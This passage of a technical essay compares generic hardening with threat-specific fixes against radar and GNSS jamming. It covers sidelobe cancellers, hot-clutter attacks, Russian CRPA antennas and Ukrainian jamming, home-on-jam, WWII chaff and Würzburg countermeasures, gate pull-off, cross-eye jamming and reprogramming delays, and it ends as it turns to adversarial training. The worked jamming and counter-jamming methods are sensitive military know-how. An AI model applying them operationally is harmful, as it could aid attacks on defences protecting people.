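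Adding this up over every possible x shows that the optimal test's probability of blanking a jammer, minus the rival's, is at least ζ times the same difference for targets. The rival can therefore be more likely to blank a jammer only if it is also more likely to blank a target.

To calculate the two probabilities, the radar needs the strengths of the target's echo and the jamming relative to the noise. It seldom has either value, so Coşkun and Candan offer the optimal test only as a benchmark. The blanker uses neither value while it operates, but its designer must decide in advance how weak a target is worth protecting.

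In their design example, the jamming is 5 dB above the noise in the main channel, after the sidelobes have weakened it. The designer wants to blank it at least 90 percent of the time and to lose at most 5 percent of targets. If the weakest target is 9 dB above the noise, the blanker needs a gain margin of 10 dB. If the weakest target is 12 dB above the noise, about 7 dB is enough. Their equations for Swerling 1 targets give these results:

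| Weakest target, above noise | Gain margin β² | Threshold F | Maisel blanker blanks the jammer | Optimal test blanks the jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dB | 7 dB (5.0) | 2.1 | 76% | 90% |
| 9 dB | 8 dB (6.3) | 2.1 | 82% | 92% |
| 9 dB | 10 dB (10) | 2.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 12 dB | 7 dB (5.0) | 1.1 | 89% | 93% |

The gap is small when F is far below the gain margin and large when the two are close. Weak targets and strict limits on wrongly blanking targets both raise F. With a margin of 5 dB and 1 percent of targets lost, the gap is large even for targets 16 dB above the noise. If the designer accepts losing 10 percent, it becomes large only for targets near 5 dB. Coşkun and Candan found the same pattern for steadier echoes, which allow a lower threshold. They also note that, for perfectly steady echoes, the gap shrinks as the jamming gets stronger.

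They also calculated the weakest jamming that the blanker handles well, which they define as blanking the jamming 90 percent of the time and staying within five percentage points of the optimal test. For targets 9 dB above the noise, this minimum is about 13 dB with a margin of 7 dB, 10 dB with a margin of 8 dB, 7 dB with a margin of 9 dB, and 5 dB with a margin of 10 dB.

With a 10 dB margin, the blanker does as well as the optimal test does with 7 dB, so in this example a designer can make up for not knowing the strengths of the jammer and the echo by building an antenna with sidelobes 3 dB lower. Only part of that 3 dB makes up for ignorance about the attacker, because the optimal test also uses the echo's strength. The comparison leaves out more serious ignorance, since both tests assume that a single jammer is in the sidelobes and that the designer knows the antenna gains. Neither test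 protects against a jammer that breaks those assumptions.

### Subtracting continuous noise

Maisel recommends blanking against pulsed interference and against strong targets in the sidelobes. When a 1-microsecond false echo arrives, the blanker shuts the receiver for about a microsecond and the radar loses 150 metres of range in one direction. Continuous noise keeps the ratio v/u above F, so the receiver stays shut.

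A noise jammer may even find a radar with a blanker easier to defeat than one without. Suppose the echo has power S in the main channel and the jamming has power J there. The auxiliary channel receives almost none of the echo and β²J of the jamming, so if receiver noise is small, the blanker discards the echo when roughly

$$\frac{\beta^2 J}{S + J} > F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad J > \frac{F}{\beta^2 - F}\,S.$$

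With F at 2.1 and β² at 10, noise about a quarter as strong as the echo is enough to trigger the blanker and suppress an echo that the radar could otherwise have detected.

Sidelobe cancellation keeps the receiver open and subtracts the jamming instead. It uses the same kind of auxiliary antenna, but as a source of a clean copy of the jamming. If m is the signal in the main channel and a the signal in the auxiliary channel, the canceller outputs

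$$y = m - w\,a,$$

where the weight w changes the strength and phase of the copy. The canceller adjusts w until the output power is as low as possible, which happens when

$$w = \frac{E[m\,a^*]}{E[|a|^2]}.$$

Here E denotes an average and the star a complex conjugate. The numerator measures the correlation between the two channels. The jamming appears in both, so the weight settles at the value that cancels it. The echo hardly appears in the auxiliary channel, so it passes through almost unchanged. In a common design, the Howells–Applebaum loop, a feedback circuit continuously measures the correlation between the output and the auxiliary signal and adjusts w until the correlation is zero.

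Cancellation does not depend on the jammer's waveform, and the designer does not have to know where the jammer is. IEEE's *Adaptive Sidelobe Cancellation (ASLC) of Noise Jammers* gives this as the reason for using low-gain auxiliary antennas, which receive from a wide range of directions.

In theory, a single strong jammer would leave a residue of only 1/β² times the receiver noise, or a tenth of the noise with a 10 dB margin. Real cancellers do less well, reducing the jamming by 25 to 35 dB according to Goktun and Oruc's *Sidelobe canceller jamming using hot-clutter* (2004), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Burn-through range against a distant jammer grows as the fourth root of this reduction, so the range increases by a factor of 4 to 7.5, until the receiver's own noise becomes the limit.

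### One auxiliary channel for each jammer

With one weight, a canceller can remove jamming from one direction. Against jammers in directions $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$, a canceller with N auxiliary antennas must find weights that satisfy

$$g(\theta_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, a_i(\theta_k) \qquad \text{for every } k = 1, \ldots, K,$$

where g is the main antenna's response and $a_i$ the response of auxiliary antenna i. This is a set of K equations with N unknowns. It generally has a solution when K is no larger than N, and the result is an antenna pattern with a null, a direction of almost no sensitivity, towards each jammer. With more jammers than weights, the canceller can only compromise between them, and some jamming remains.

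Goktun and Oruc therefore count one auxiliary antenna for each jammer, while the IEEE rule of thumb adds a spare when there are several jammers. Adding channels was difficult in the analogue radars they describe because the loops disturbed one another, so designers used at most four loops, and more often two or three.

An attacker can exceed that number without adding jammers. If a jammer illuminates both the radar and the ground in front of it, the reflections, called hot clutter, arrive from new directions, and each one well separated from the direct signal uses up another weight. Goktun and Oruc simulated these reflections because the equations that govern the loops have no exact solution. A reflection with 1 percent of the jamming signal's magnitude reduced the cancellation by 18 dB in a canceller with one loop, and by 11 dB in cancellers with two or three. In the worst case they tried,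 reflections reduced the cancellation by 36 dB and the radar's operating range by 87 percent. Extra loops recovered up to 20 dB.

Faster loops solve only part of the problem. The weights have to change quickly because reflections change as the jammer moves, but a loop that responds quickly also responds to random noise, so its weights never settle. Goktun and Oruc found that this loop noise considerably reduced the cancellation.

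Sidelobe cancellation protects against jamming with any waveform, but only from a limited number of directions. The designer assumes that an attacker cannot afford jammers in many places. Goktun and Oruc argue that reflections are much cheaper than additional jamming aircraft, which weakens that assumption wherever the terrain reflects well.

### Jamming in the main lobe

Neither method helps much when the jammer is in the main lobe. Such a jammer produces the same ratio as a target, ω², so the blanker leaves the receiver open. The auxiliary antenna receives the jamming too weakly for the canceller to subtract it cleanly. If that antenna is 30 dB below the main lobe, the canceller has to amplify its copy of the jamming a thousandfold in power, which amplifies the auxiliary channel's noise by the same factor. A null in the middle of the main lobe would also remove the echo of any aircraft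 in that direction. An aircraft that carries its own jammer is always in the main lobe when the radar looks at it, so neither method does much against self-protection jamming.

A radar with several receiving beams can do somewhat better. In a Lockheed Martin patent, *Combining sidelobe canceller and mainlobe canceller for adaptive monopulse radar processing*, Yu and Murrow (2005) propose cancelling the jammers in the sidelobes first, then using a separate canceller for a jammer in the main lobe. Their radar uses monopulse, which finds a target's direction by comparing the signals in several beams on a single pulse. Ordinary cancellation would distort the beams and spoil this comparison, so the first stage keeps the main lobe's shape fixed. The second stage can handle only one jammer, and a target directly in line with that jammer remains hidden.

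Masters lists cheaper responses to jamming. A narrower beam separates the jammer from more of the aircraft near it. The radar can also switch its receiver off whenever the main lobe sweeps across the jammer, so that it detects nothing in that direction but the rest of the display stays clear.

### Anti-jam antennas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is testing the limit on how many jammers can be cancelled, although in satellite navigation receivers rather than radars. Russian drones, glide bombs and missiles navigate by satellite signals, which Ukraine jams from the ground. To resist the jamming, Russia fits the weapons with controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs), such as the Kometa family. A CRPA has several small elements, and a processor combines their outputs with adjustable weights so that nulls point at the jammers and the antenna still receives most satellites.

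An antenna with N elements can form N − 1 independent nulls. One weight has to stay fixed, because setting every weight to zero would remove the satellite signals along with the jamming. News reports usually put the limit one higher, at one jammer per element. NV's *Russian cruise missiles now more resistant to jamming*, for example, cites analysts who expect a 16-element antenna to need 16 sources of interference. Jammers that are close together as seen from the weapon may also share a null, so the limit applies to the number of separate directions, counting only jammers strong enough to matter.

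Russia and Ukraine have both acted on this count. According to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*, Russia put eight-channel antennas on glide bombs in early 2024, and a Ukrainian team called Night Watch responded with "eight-fold jamming coverage". By April 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, new glide bombs had 12 channels, and a Shahed attack drone found that January had 16. Militarnyi's *More Resistant to Electronic Warfare* later described a Russian-made 16-element antenna on another guided bomb.

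In 2026 Ukrainian specialists examined a 32-element antenna from a Geran-4, a Russian strike drone. Militarnyi's *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga, Was Found* (2026) explains that it is two 16-element antennas in one housing, one working near 1,575 MHz, the main navigation band, and the other near 1,227 MHz. Each half can therefore cancel only about 15 jammers in its own band. The second band still helps the drone, because Ukraine now has to jam both.

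Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reports an estimate from intelligence officials and experts that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. That is about what the algebra predicts, since doubling the number of elements per band raises the number of nulls from seven to fifteen. The estimate is not a measurement, but it is consistent with the idea that the number of jammers an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of channels. NV puts the price of such antennas at up to tens of thousands of dollars each. Russia evidently thinks this worthwhile, since Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements*, reports an order for more than 100,000 Kometa modules.

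Enough jamming can apparently still work. After 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv on December 2, 2026, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that one jamming system over the city had stopped drones from finding targets by satellite, while another had cut the radio links of remotely controlled drones. The drones fell back on autonomous guidance and struck almost at random, and nine people died, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Beskrestnov did not give the number of jammers or the type of antenna on the drones, so the attack does not establish how many jammers a 16-element antenna can resist. It does show that drones can keep attacking without the jammed signals. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* points out that jamming satellite and radio signals does not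 affect a drone that uses neither.

### Steering on the jammer's own signal

Home-on-jam uses the jamming as a guidance signal. A radar-guided missile normally steers by the target's echo. If noise hides the echo, the missile can measure the direction of the noise and fly towards it instead. The noise is far stronger than the echo, and it gets stronger as the missile approaches.

Direction is enough for an interception. If two moving objects get closer while the bearing from one to the other stays constant, they will collide. The usual steering rule, proportional navigation, therefore turns the missile to stop the bearing from changing. Its sideways acceleration is

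$$a = k\,V_c\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\dot\theta$ is the rate at which the bearing to the target rotates, $V_c$ is the speed at which the two approach each other, and k is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Range does not appear in the rule. The missile does need the closing speed, which it would normally get from the echo's Doppler shift, but a rough estimate works because k has some latitude.

The lack of range matters more before launch. Noise jamming fills every range along the jammer's direction, so a single radar can measure the jammer's direction but not its distance. The crew may not know whether the jammer is 30 km away and within the missile's reach, or 200 km away and far beyond it. In the corresponding radar mode, which Masters calls track-on-jam, the radar uses the jammer as a beacon and follows only its bearing.

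A second radar at another site can supply the missing range by triangulation. If the sites are a distance b apart and measure angles A and B between the line joining them and the jammer, the jammer's range from the first site is

$$R = \frac{b \sin B}{\sin(A + B)}.$$

Accuracy falls quickly with distance. If two sites are 50 km apart and the jammer is 200 km away, roughly at right angles to the line between them, an error of a tenth of a degree in one bearing shifts the estimated range by about 1.4 km. That is accurate enough to direct a fighter towards the jammer, and the fighter can then use its own sensors.

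Several jammers make triangulation ambiguous. Two sites that each detect N jammers get N bearings apiece, and these cross at up to N² points. Only N of the crossings are real jammers, and Jacobus and Bark call the rest ghosts. Ten jammers can produce up to ninety. A computer can discard ghosts that move too fast for an aircraft, note the order in which jammers appear, or look for small differences between their signals, but Jacobus and Bark found none of these methods entirely satisfactory. They saw more promise in comparing the noise waveforms received at the two sites, since a match identifies the source and the difference in arrival time helps to locate it. In 1977 they judged the methods in operational use wholly inadequate against sophisticated jammers, despite more than twenty years of experience.

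A jammer on the ground is easier to locate from the air, because an aircraft or bomb that knows its own height h can calculate the range from the angle φ down to the jammer. Over flat ground, the range is h/sin φ. A bomb able to measure that angle could in principle steer toward a navigation jammer as a missile steers toward an airborne one. The many jammers needed against a 16-element antenna would then all be potential targets.

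### How jammers avoid the missile

The simplest way for a jamming aircraft to counter home-on-jam is to stop transmitting, but then the radar can detect it again. Home-on-jam is valuable even when no missile is fired, because it makes the crew weigh concealment against the risk of attracting one.

Two aircraft can share the risk by taking turns to jam, a technique called blinking. The missile starts towards one aircraft and has to turn when the other starts jamming. Suppose the aircraft fly 500 metres apart, and the missile approaches at 900 metres a second and can accelerate sideways at up to 300 metres per second squared, about 30 times gravity. If the jamming switches when the missile is 1 km away, it has 1.1 seconds left and can move about 185 metres sideways. It then passes about 185 metres from one aircraft and 315 metres from the other. If the aircraft switch too early, the missile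 has time to correct its course. Blinking also makes sidelobe cancellation harder, because the canceller's weights must settle again each time the jamming comes from a new direction.

Decoys exploit the assumption that the noise comes from something worth hitting. Masters lists expendable jammers and active decoys among the attacker's tools, and an aircraft can also tow a small transmitter. The missile homes correctly on the signal but destroys a cheap device. Home-on-jam is generic because it works with any waveform whose direction the missile can measure, but direction alone does not identify what is transmitting.

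A distant jammer avoids the problem by staying outside the range of enemy weapons, which Goktun and Oruc give as the attraction of jamming from far back, but it needs much more power. If a jammer flying with its target 50 km from the radar, in the main lobe, moves back to 200 km and off to the side, the longer distance alone means it needs 16 times the power for the same effect. Sidelobes 30 dB below the main lobe multiply that by a thousand, and a canceller that removes another 30 dB multiplies it by a thousand again, for a total of 16 million. A large aircraft with a directional antenna can make up part of the difference, and reflections off the ground can make up more by overloading the canceller.

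## Fixes aimed at one jamming technique

Threat-specific fixes exploit some peculiarity of the jamming signal, whereas cancellers and home-on-jam exploit the direction it comes from. The best-documented contest between such fixes and the jamming they targeted began over Hamburg in July 1943.

### Chaff and the Würzburg

The Würzburg radar aimed Germany's heavy anti-aircraft guns at night and through cloud. Germany built between 3,000 and 4,000 of the main version, which worked at 553 to 566 MHz. On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers attacked Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of 2,000 aluminium strips, called chaff, every minute. Chaff reflects radio waves most strongly when the strips are about half a wavelength long, or 27 cm for the Würzburg. On the radar, a cloud of chaff looked like a crowd of aircraft. British losses fell from 5.4 percent before chaff to 1.5 percent with it,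 according to an Air Force pamphlet reprinted by the USAF Test Pilot School.

According to a US intelligence report of June 1945, reproduced in Price's *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (1985), the Germans investigated chaff in 1940, found it so effective that they stopped the work, and kept the results secret for fear the Allies would learn of them. A test station nevertheless suggested in January 1943 that researchers look into a countermeasure based on the Doppler effect, according to a wartime timeline in *Düppel considerations*. Two scientists devised such a device, Würzlaus, within two weeks of the Hamburg raid, and engineers demonstrated it on 10 August.

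Würzlaus used Doppler processing to separate fast aircraft from slow chaff, with a steady oscillator as the reference for the phase of each echo. A target approaching at speed v shifts the echo's frequency by

$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda}.$$

The Doppler shift from a bomber flying at 100 metres a second straight towards a Würzburg is about 370 Hz. Chaff loses its forward speed soon after release and then drifts with the wind, so a wind of 10 metres a second shifts its echo by at most 37 Hz. Under ideal conditions, Würzlaus could track an aircraft whose echo had a third of the amplitude of the chaff's. But it needed a skilled operator and worked much less well when the wind moved the chaff. An aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight also produces very little Doppler shift.

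A second device, Nürnberg, let the operator listen for the flutter that turning propellers add to an echo. Its designers hoped to aim guns with it, but it was not accurate enough. Crews used it to keep the radar roughly on target until a gap in the chaff let Würzlaus take over.

Within three months of the raid, 60 percent of Würzburgs had both devices. A US wartime magazine article, transcribed in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, reports that the devices reduced the radar's range so much that Allied analysts at first thought them ineffective, but prisoners captured in Normandy said they worked.

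### Changing frequency

American bombers began using a noise jammer called Carpet in October 1943. The Luftwaffe had expected noise jamming since February 1942, when British paratroops captured a Würzburg radar, and had already ordered a modification called Wismar. Wismar gave the radar a second band, 517 to 529 MHz, and made retuning faster. Price reports that a practised crew could change frequency within a band in under a minute. Changing bands took about four minutes and needed a mechanic.

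Operators estimated that they could then track for about three minutes before they were jammed again. If so, and if there was always a clear frequency to move to, a crew that changed frequency within a band could track for three minutes in every four, and one that changed bands for three in every seven.

Würzlaus exploited the slowness of chaff, so it was a threat-specific fix. Wismar relied on the attacker's limited supply of jammers, so it was closer to generic hardening, though it was a very slow form of frequency agility. It still made the attack more expensive. In autumn 1943, twenty bombers with jammers tuned half a megahertz apart could cover the whole Würzburg band. By the following summer, the radars had spread out in frequency and the formations were smaller, so the Americans needed many more jammers. They bought 14,453 of one later model, Carpet III, for about $8 million. They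 also trained operators to find the strongest radars with a search receiver and tune jammers to them during the flight.

Wismar let Würzburg radars change frequency to avoid jamming, but it did not protect them from chaff. One common American type of chaff worked from 510 to 595 MHz, which covers both Würzburg bands. Würzlaus, which did protect against chaff, needed delicate adjustment after every change of frequency, so crews could not use the two together in combat. Changing frequency to escape jamming therefore meant losing protection from chaff. American bombers used both noise jamming and chaff from December 1943. One German general later said that noise jamming alone would have failed, because some radars would soon have found a clear frequency, but chaff removed that option.

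Engineers solved the conflict with Tastlaus, a Doppler device that did not need retuning, but it reached the field in quantity only in November 1944. The US 8th Air Force had already raised its monthly use of chaff from 40 tons in February 1944 to 355 tons in May. The power of a chaff echo grows in proportion to the number of strips, and Würzlaus could handle chaff echoes with up to three times the amplitude, or nine times the power, of an aircraft's echo. A chaff cloud that matched the aircraft's echo would therefore reach that limit with nine times as much foil in the same space. Some of the increase in tonnage came from larger raids, but the Germans reported that by late 1944 the chaff was too dense for Würzlaus most of the time.

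| Device | What it relied on | What it achieved | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Würzlaus | Chaff moves slowly | Tracking through chaff echoes of up to three times the aircraft's amplitude | Wind, dense chaff, difficult tuning |
| Nürnberg | Propellers make an echo flutter | Rough tracking | Too inaccurate to aim guns |
| Wismar | The attacker has too few jammers for every frequency | About three minutes of tracking after each change | No effect on chaff; could not be used with Würzlaus |
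| Tastlaus | Chaff moves slowly | Protection from chaff while changing frequency | Arrived late; chaff and noise were often too strong |
| K-Laus | Chaff moves slowly | Tracking through chaff echoes of 15 to 20 times the aircraft's amplitude | Only about 125 radars had it; noise defeated it |

The 1945 report concludes that chaff and noise together reduced radar-controlled gunfire to about a quarter of its normal effectiveness. Members of the organisation that had developed the jammers wrote it, relying mostly on prisoners' memories. Of fifteen Würzburg operators asked how often they could track through the jamming, five said never and one said 80 percent of the time. But ammunition figures also suggest that jamming made the guns much less effective. Guns around Berlin fired about 800 shells for each bomber shot down when conditions were good and about 3,000 when they were bad, mainly because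 jamming kept them from aiming accurately.

By late 1944, the German experts saw only two remedies that did not need long research, both forms of hardening: a wider spread of frequencies and more transmitter power. They planned a one-megawatt Würzburg, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the standard set, but did not finish it. A hundredfold increase in power multiplies burn-through range by ten against a noise jammer on the target, but it does not help against chaff, because the chaff's echo grows as much as the aircraft's. Radars that widened the spread of frequencies by moving to a third band, 440 to 470 MHz, met little noise jamming in early 1945, but chaff still worked against them.

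### Dragging the range gate away

Chaff hides an aircraft among false echoes. A jammer can also use a single false echo to pull a radar off an aircraft it has already locked on to.

A tracking radar ignores most of what it receives. It opens a short window, called the range gate, around the time when it expects the next echo. Geise (1997), in *ECM Techniques Generation*, a US Air Force briefing, describes a common design that splits the gate into an early half and a late half. If the two halves collect energies $E$ and $L$, the tracker can calculate

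$$e = \frac{L - E}{L + E}$$

and move the gate later when e is positive and earlier when it is negative. The gate settles where the halves balance, with the echo in the middle.

In range-gate pull-off, a repeater on the aircraft starts by returning each pulse with as little delay as possible, but much stronger than the echo. The receiver reduces its amplification to suit the stronger signal. The jammer then adds a little more delay to each copy. While both signals are inside the gate, it follows roughly their average position, weighted by power:

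$$R_{gate} \approx \frac{S R + J R_J}{S + J},$$

where R is the aircraft's range and $R_J$ the false target's. If the false echo is ten times as strong as the true one, the gate sits ten elevenths of the way towards it. Soon the true echo falls outside the gate altogether. The jammer then switches off, and the radar is left tracking nothing and has to search for the aircraft again.

The false target must move plausibly. If it accelerates away from the aircraft at 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity, it moves 1.5 km in ten seconds and reaches a relative speed of 300 metres a second. Masters lists two fixes against implausible movement. One limits the acceleration that the tracker will follow. The other compares the rate at which the range is changing with the speed given by the Doppler shift. A simple repeater fails that comparison because it delays the pulse without changing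 its frequency. But Geise describes jammers that change delay and frequency together so that the two speeds agree. Digital memory makes such copies easier to produce.

### Leading edges and cover pulses

Leading-edge tracking exploits the repeater's unavoidable delay. Even a jammer that reacts in 50 nanoseconds puts its false echo 7.5 metres behind the true one, so the front edge of the combined signal comes from the aircraft. The tracker follows that edge and ignores whatever arrives later, however strong it is.

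A radar that uses only the first tenth of a 1-microsecond pulse gets only a tenth of the pulse's energy. It loses 10 dB of sensitivity, which reduces the range at which it can track a given target by about 44 percent.

The jammer can respond with a cover pulse. If the radar transmits exactly 1,000 pulses a second, the jammer can predict when the next one will arrive and start transmitting just before it, so the leading edge of the signal the radar receives comes from the jammer. By starting a little earlier each time, the jammer can draw the gate towards the radar and away from the aircraft.

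This works only if the jammer can predict the pulse. A radar can prevent that by randomly changing its frequency or jittering its timing, which means varying the interval between pulses. If each interval varies by up to 50 microseconds either way, the jammer has to transmit for 100 microseconds to be sure of hiding the front of a 1-microsecond pulse, about a hundred times as long as it would without jitter.

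Used alone, leading-edge tracking fails against a cover pulse. Adding random pulse timing or frequency makes it much more like generic hardening, because the jammer then has to react after the pulse arrives or use far more energy, whatever waveform it sends.

The 1987 Air Force pamphlet that USAF Test Pilot School reprints warns that most fixes work only against particular types of jamming and may reduce a radar's range or sensitivity. For example, it says that jittered pulse timing rules out moving-target filtering, which removes stationary objects such as hills by subtracting each set of echoes from the previous set. Older radars stored the previous echoes in a delay line whose length matched the pulse interval. If the interval changes by 50 microseconds, the stored echo from a hill is 7.5 km out of place and does not cancel. Digital storage can line the echoes up again, but uneven intervals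 still make speed harder to measure.

Moving-target filtering also removes most chaff, by the same principle as Würzlaus. A radar that varied the timing of its pulses to counter deception jamming could therefore lose its protection against chaff, as a Würzburg crew did when it changed frequency.

### Conical scan

A tracking radar also has to know in which direction to turn its antenna. The Würzburg and many later radars used conical scan, in which the beam points slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and circles around it. The Würzburg's beam circled 25 times a second. An aircraft on the axis gives a steady echo. If it is off the axis by a small angle ε, the echo grows stronger each time the beam swings towards it:

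$$S(t) = S\,[1 + 2k\varepsilon \cos(2\pi f_s t - \varphi)].$$

Here $f_s$ is the scan rate, φ is the aircraft's direction from the axis, and k measures how quickly the beam's gain changes with angle. The factor of 2 appears because the beam's tilt affects both the outgoing pulse and the returning echo. Motors turn the antenna in the direction φ until the variation disappears.

Because the outgoing beam circles too, the pulses that reach the aircraft rise and fall at the same rate. A jammer can measure this pattern and reverse it, transmitting strongly when the radar's pulses are weak and weakly when they are strong. Suppose the jamming has an average power J at the receiver and the jammer varies it by a fraction m. The variation that reaches the motors is then proportional to

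$$(2S + J)\,k\varepsilon - J m.$$

When this is negative, the motors turn the antenna away from the aircraft. The antenna settles where the expression is zero, at an error of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{k\,(1 + 2S/J)}.$$

For example, suppose the gain changes by 10 percent for each tenth of a degree, the jamming is ten times as strong as the echo, and the jammer varies its power by half. The antenna then points about 0.42 degrees off target, which is 145 metres at a range of 20 km.

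The radar can hide its scan by transmitting with a fixed beam and scanning only on reception. The pulses that reach the aircraft are then steady, so the jammer has no pattern to reverse. This halves the variation in the radar's own echo, because the beam's tilt now affects only the return.

The range of practical scan rates is still roughly known, so the jammer can try them all. Suppose the rate lies somewhere between 30 and 80 Hz and the antenna's motors respond only to variations within half a hertz of it. A jammer that sweeps through the range in 50 seconds disturbs the antenna for only one second in each sweep. Geise describes an improvement that uses the radar's reaction. When the sweep reaches the hidden scan rate, the antenna jerks away from the aircraft, and the pulses reaching the aircraft change in strength. The jammer detects this "jog" and can then stay at that rate. The radar's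 designer can respond by varying the scan rate, which forces the jammer to search again.

### Is monopulse a fix or hardening?

Conical scan is vulnerable because it compares echoes received at different times, and a jammer can change its power in between. Monopulse compares several beams at the same moment. With four beams whose outputs are A, B, C and D, the horizontal error is

$$\Delta_{az} = \frac{(A + D) - (B + C)}{A + B + C + D}.$$

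A similar comparison gives the vertical error. If a jammer on the aircraft doubles its power, all four outputs double and the ratio stays the same. Varying the jammer's power therefore doesn't change the measured angle, so Geise concludes that monopulse "nullifies" conventional amplitude modulation. The jammer may even help the radar by giving it a stronger signal to follow.

Monopulse is generic hardening by the definition used here, even if a designer adopts it in response to a particular jammer, because it relies on a limit to the attacker's position. It defeats every amplitude pattern from a single source, including patterns that nobody has tried, so the designer doesn't need to know the scan rates that jammers search, the depth of their modulation or the order in which they try things. It assumes that the jamming comes from one point and has the polarisation (the orientation of the wave's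 electric field) that the antenna expects. The two main countermeasures to monopulse each break one of these assumptions.

Cross-eye jamming uses two sources on the same aircraft, for instance one near each wingtip. They send almost equal signals with opposite phases, which distorts the wavefront so that it seems to come from somewhere else. If the sources are a distance d apart, with an amplitude ratio a and a phase difference φ, the radar's aim moves from the midpoint by

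$$x = \frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - a^2}{1 + a^2 + 2a\cos\varphi}.$$

With sources 10 metres apart and an amplitude ratio of 0.9, the radar's aim moves 95 metres if the phases are exactly opposite. A ten-degree phase error reduces this to about 25 metres. The attack also needs a lot of power, because the two signals nearly cancel at the radar. Here the radar receives only a hundredth of the power that the stronger source would deliver alone.

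Cross-polarisation jamming sends a wave polarised at right angles to the radar's own polarisation. The antenna receives this wave weakly, but its beams have different shapes at that polarisation, so comparing their signals can turn the antenna the wrong way. If the antenna is 25 dB less sensitive to the wrong polarisation, the jammer needs about 300 times the power. The jammer must also keep its polarisation very pure, because any part of the wave that matches the radar's polarisation reveals the true direction.

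Geise notes that both attacks often depend on first pulling the range or velocity gate away, so that no true echo competes with the jamming. Leading-edge tracking can therefore help protect monopulse, even though it does not measure angle. This makes a fix harder to judge in isolation, because it may weaken one protection and strengthen another.

Monopulse also does not protect against towed decoys, or against jamming that an aircraft bounces off the ground so that a missile steers towards the reflection.

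### How a fix reaches the field

In 1943, crews had to install Würzlaus in thousands of radars by hand. Much modern equipment stores its threat descriptions in software, which a military can update remotely. The US Air Force does this through a system called electronic warfare integrated reprogramming. The system mostly serves warning receivers and jammers, which need to recognise enemy signals and choose a response, so its timings are only a rough guide to how quickly a military could distribute a radar fix.

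The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) divides reprogramming into four steps. Analysts detect that a foreign signal has changed. Engineers use analysis and laboratory tests to work out whether the change affects American equipment. They then write and test an update, and finally send it to the units. The engineers can start before intelligence analysts confirm the change.

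The manual sets three priority levels. In an emergency, such as a condition that prevents an adequate response to a threat, the reprogramming centre stops its other work and runs around the clock. Urgent changes must reach the field within 72 hours. Routine changes usually wait for the next scheduled update.

In 2023 the commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, the unit responsible for this work, set a goal of delivering an update within three hours of detecting a new threat. Updates traditionally came three months apart, according to Breaking Defense (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that a later commander kept the three-hour goal, and that a Cold War fix could take weeks to months because the signal had to travel to a laboratory first. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, a report on an Air Force exercise, says the wing can now update more than 30 systems within three hours.

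Even that may be too slow. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, RAND, 2023) concludes that aircraft need to adapt in seconds to minutes. It distinguishes updates to threat data from updates to the main flight software, which take months, and recommends moving towards systems that use machine learning to devise a response in flight, without waiting for a laboratory.

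### How long a system stays exposed

A simple calculation shows why the delay matters so much. Suppose attackers introduce a new technique every T days, and a complete fix reaches every radar τ days after the technique first appears. The radars are then exposed for a fraction

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

of the time. If a fix takes 20 days and a new technique appears every 60, they are exposed a third of the time. If a new technique appears every 20 days, they are always exposed, because each fix arrives just as the attacker moves on.

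| Time to field a fix | New technique every 60 days | Every 20 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 72 hours | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The Würzburg crews' situation was close to the one in the top row. Carpet first flew 76 days after the Hamburg raid, while Germany took about three months to fit Würzlaus to 60 percent of its radars. The formula slightly exaggerates the crews' difficulty because some radars had Würzlaus earlier and there were few Carpets at first.

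Hardening reduces exposure because fewer new techniques work. Suppose attackers try something new every 20 days, but a well-hardened radar is vulnerable to only one attempt in four. A successful technique then appears every 80 days on average. If each fix still takes 20 days to field and the successes are evenly spaced, the radar is exposed a quarter of the time instead of all the time. Fielding fixes four times as fast without the hardening would have the same effect.

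The delay τ starts when the attacker first uses the technique, which may be long before anyone notices. Price gives an example in which the jamming side was slow to notice a new radar. In 1943 Germany introduced a new night-fighter radar, the SN-2, to replace one that chaff had made useless. The SN-2 worked near 90 MHz, where the British chaff of the time had no effect. Allied intelligence missed it for several months because its frequencies were similar to those of a familiar early warning radar, and a three-hour update would not have helped during that time.

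Some fixes also need new hardware. In the Air Force manual, possible responses to a new threat range from changing tactics to buying new equipment. Software cannot give a conical-scan radar the simultaneous beams that monopulse needs. Similarly, the Germans decided that the lasting answer to Carpet was a radar at much higher frequencies, around 3,300 MHz. They ordered 1,000 sets of one such radar, Egerland, scheduled 100 for delivery in 1944, and had one in operational use when the war ended.

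## Adversarial training

Engineers who reprogram military equipment have to wait until somebody uses a new technique. Adversarial training avoids this wait because a program generates the attacks. The designer still chooses which attacks the program generates, and that choice largely determines whether the result works like a threat-specific fix or like generic hardening.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the model's internal numbers, that make the average loss on clean examples small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each example within the budget:

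$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct class, and L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. The attacker controls the inner maximum, and the designer controls the outer minimum.

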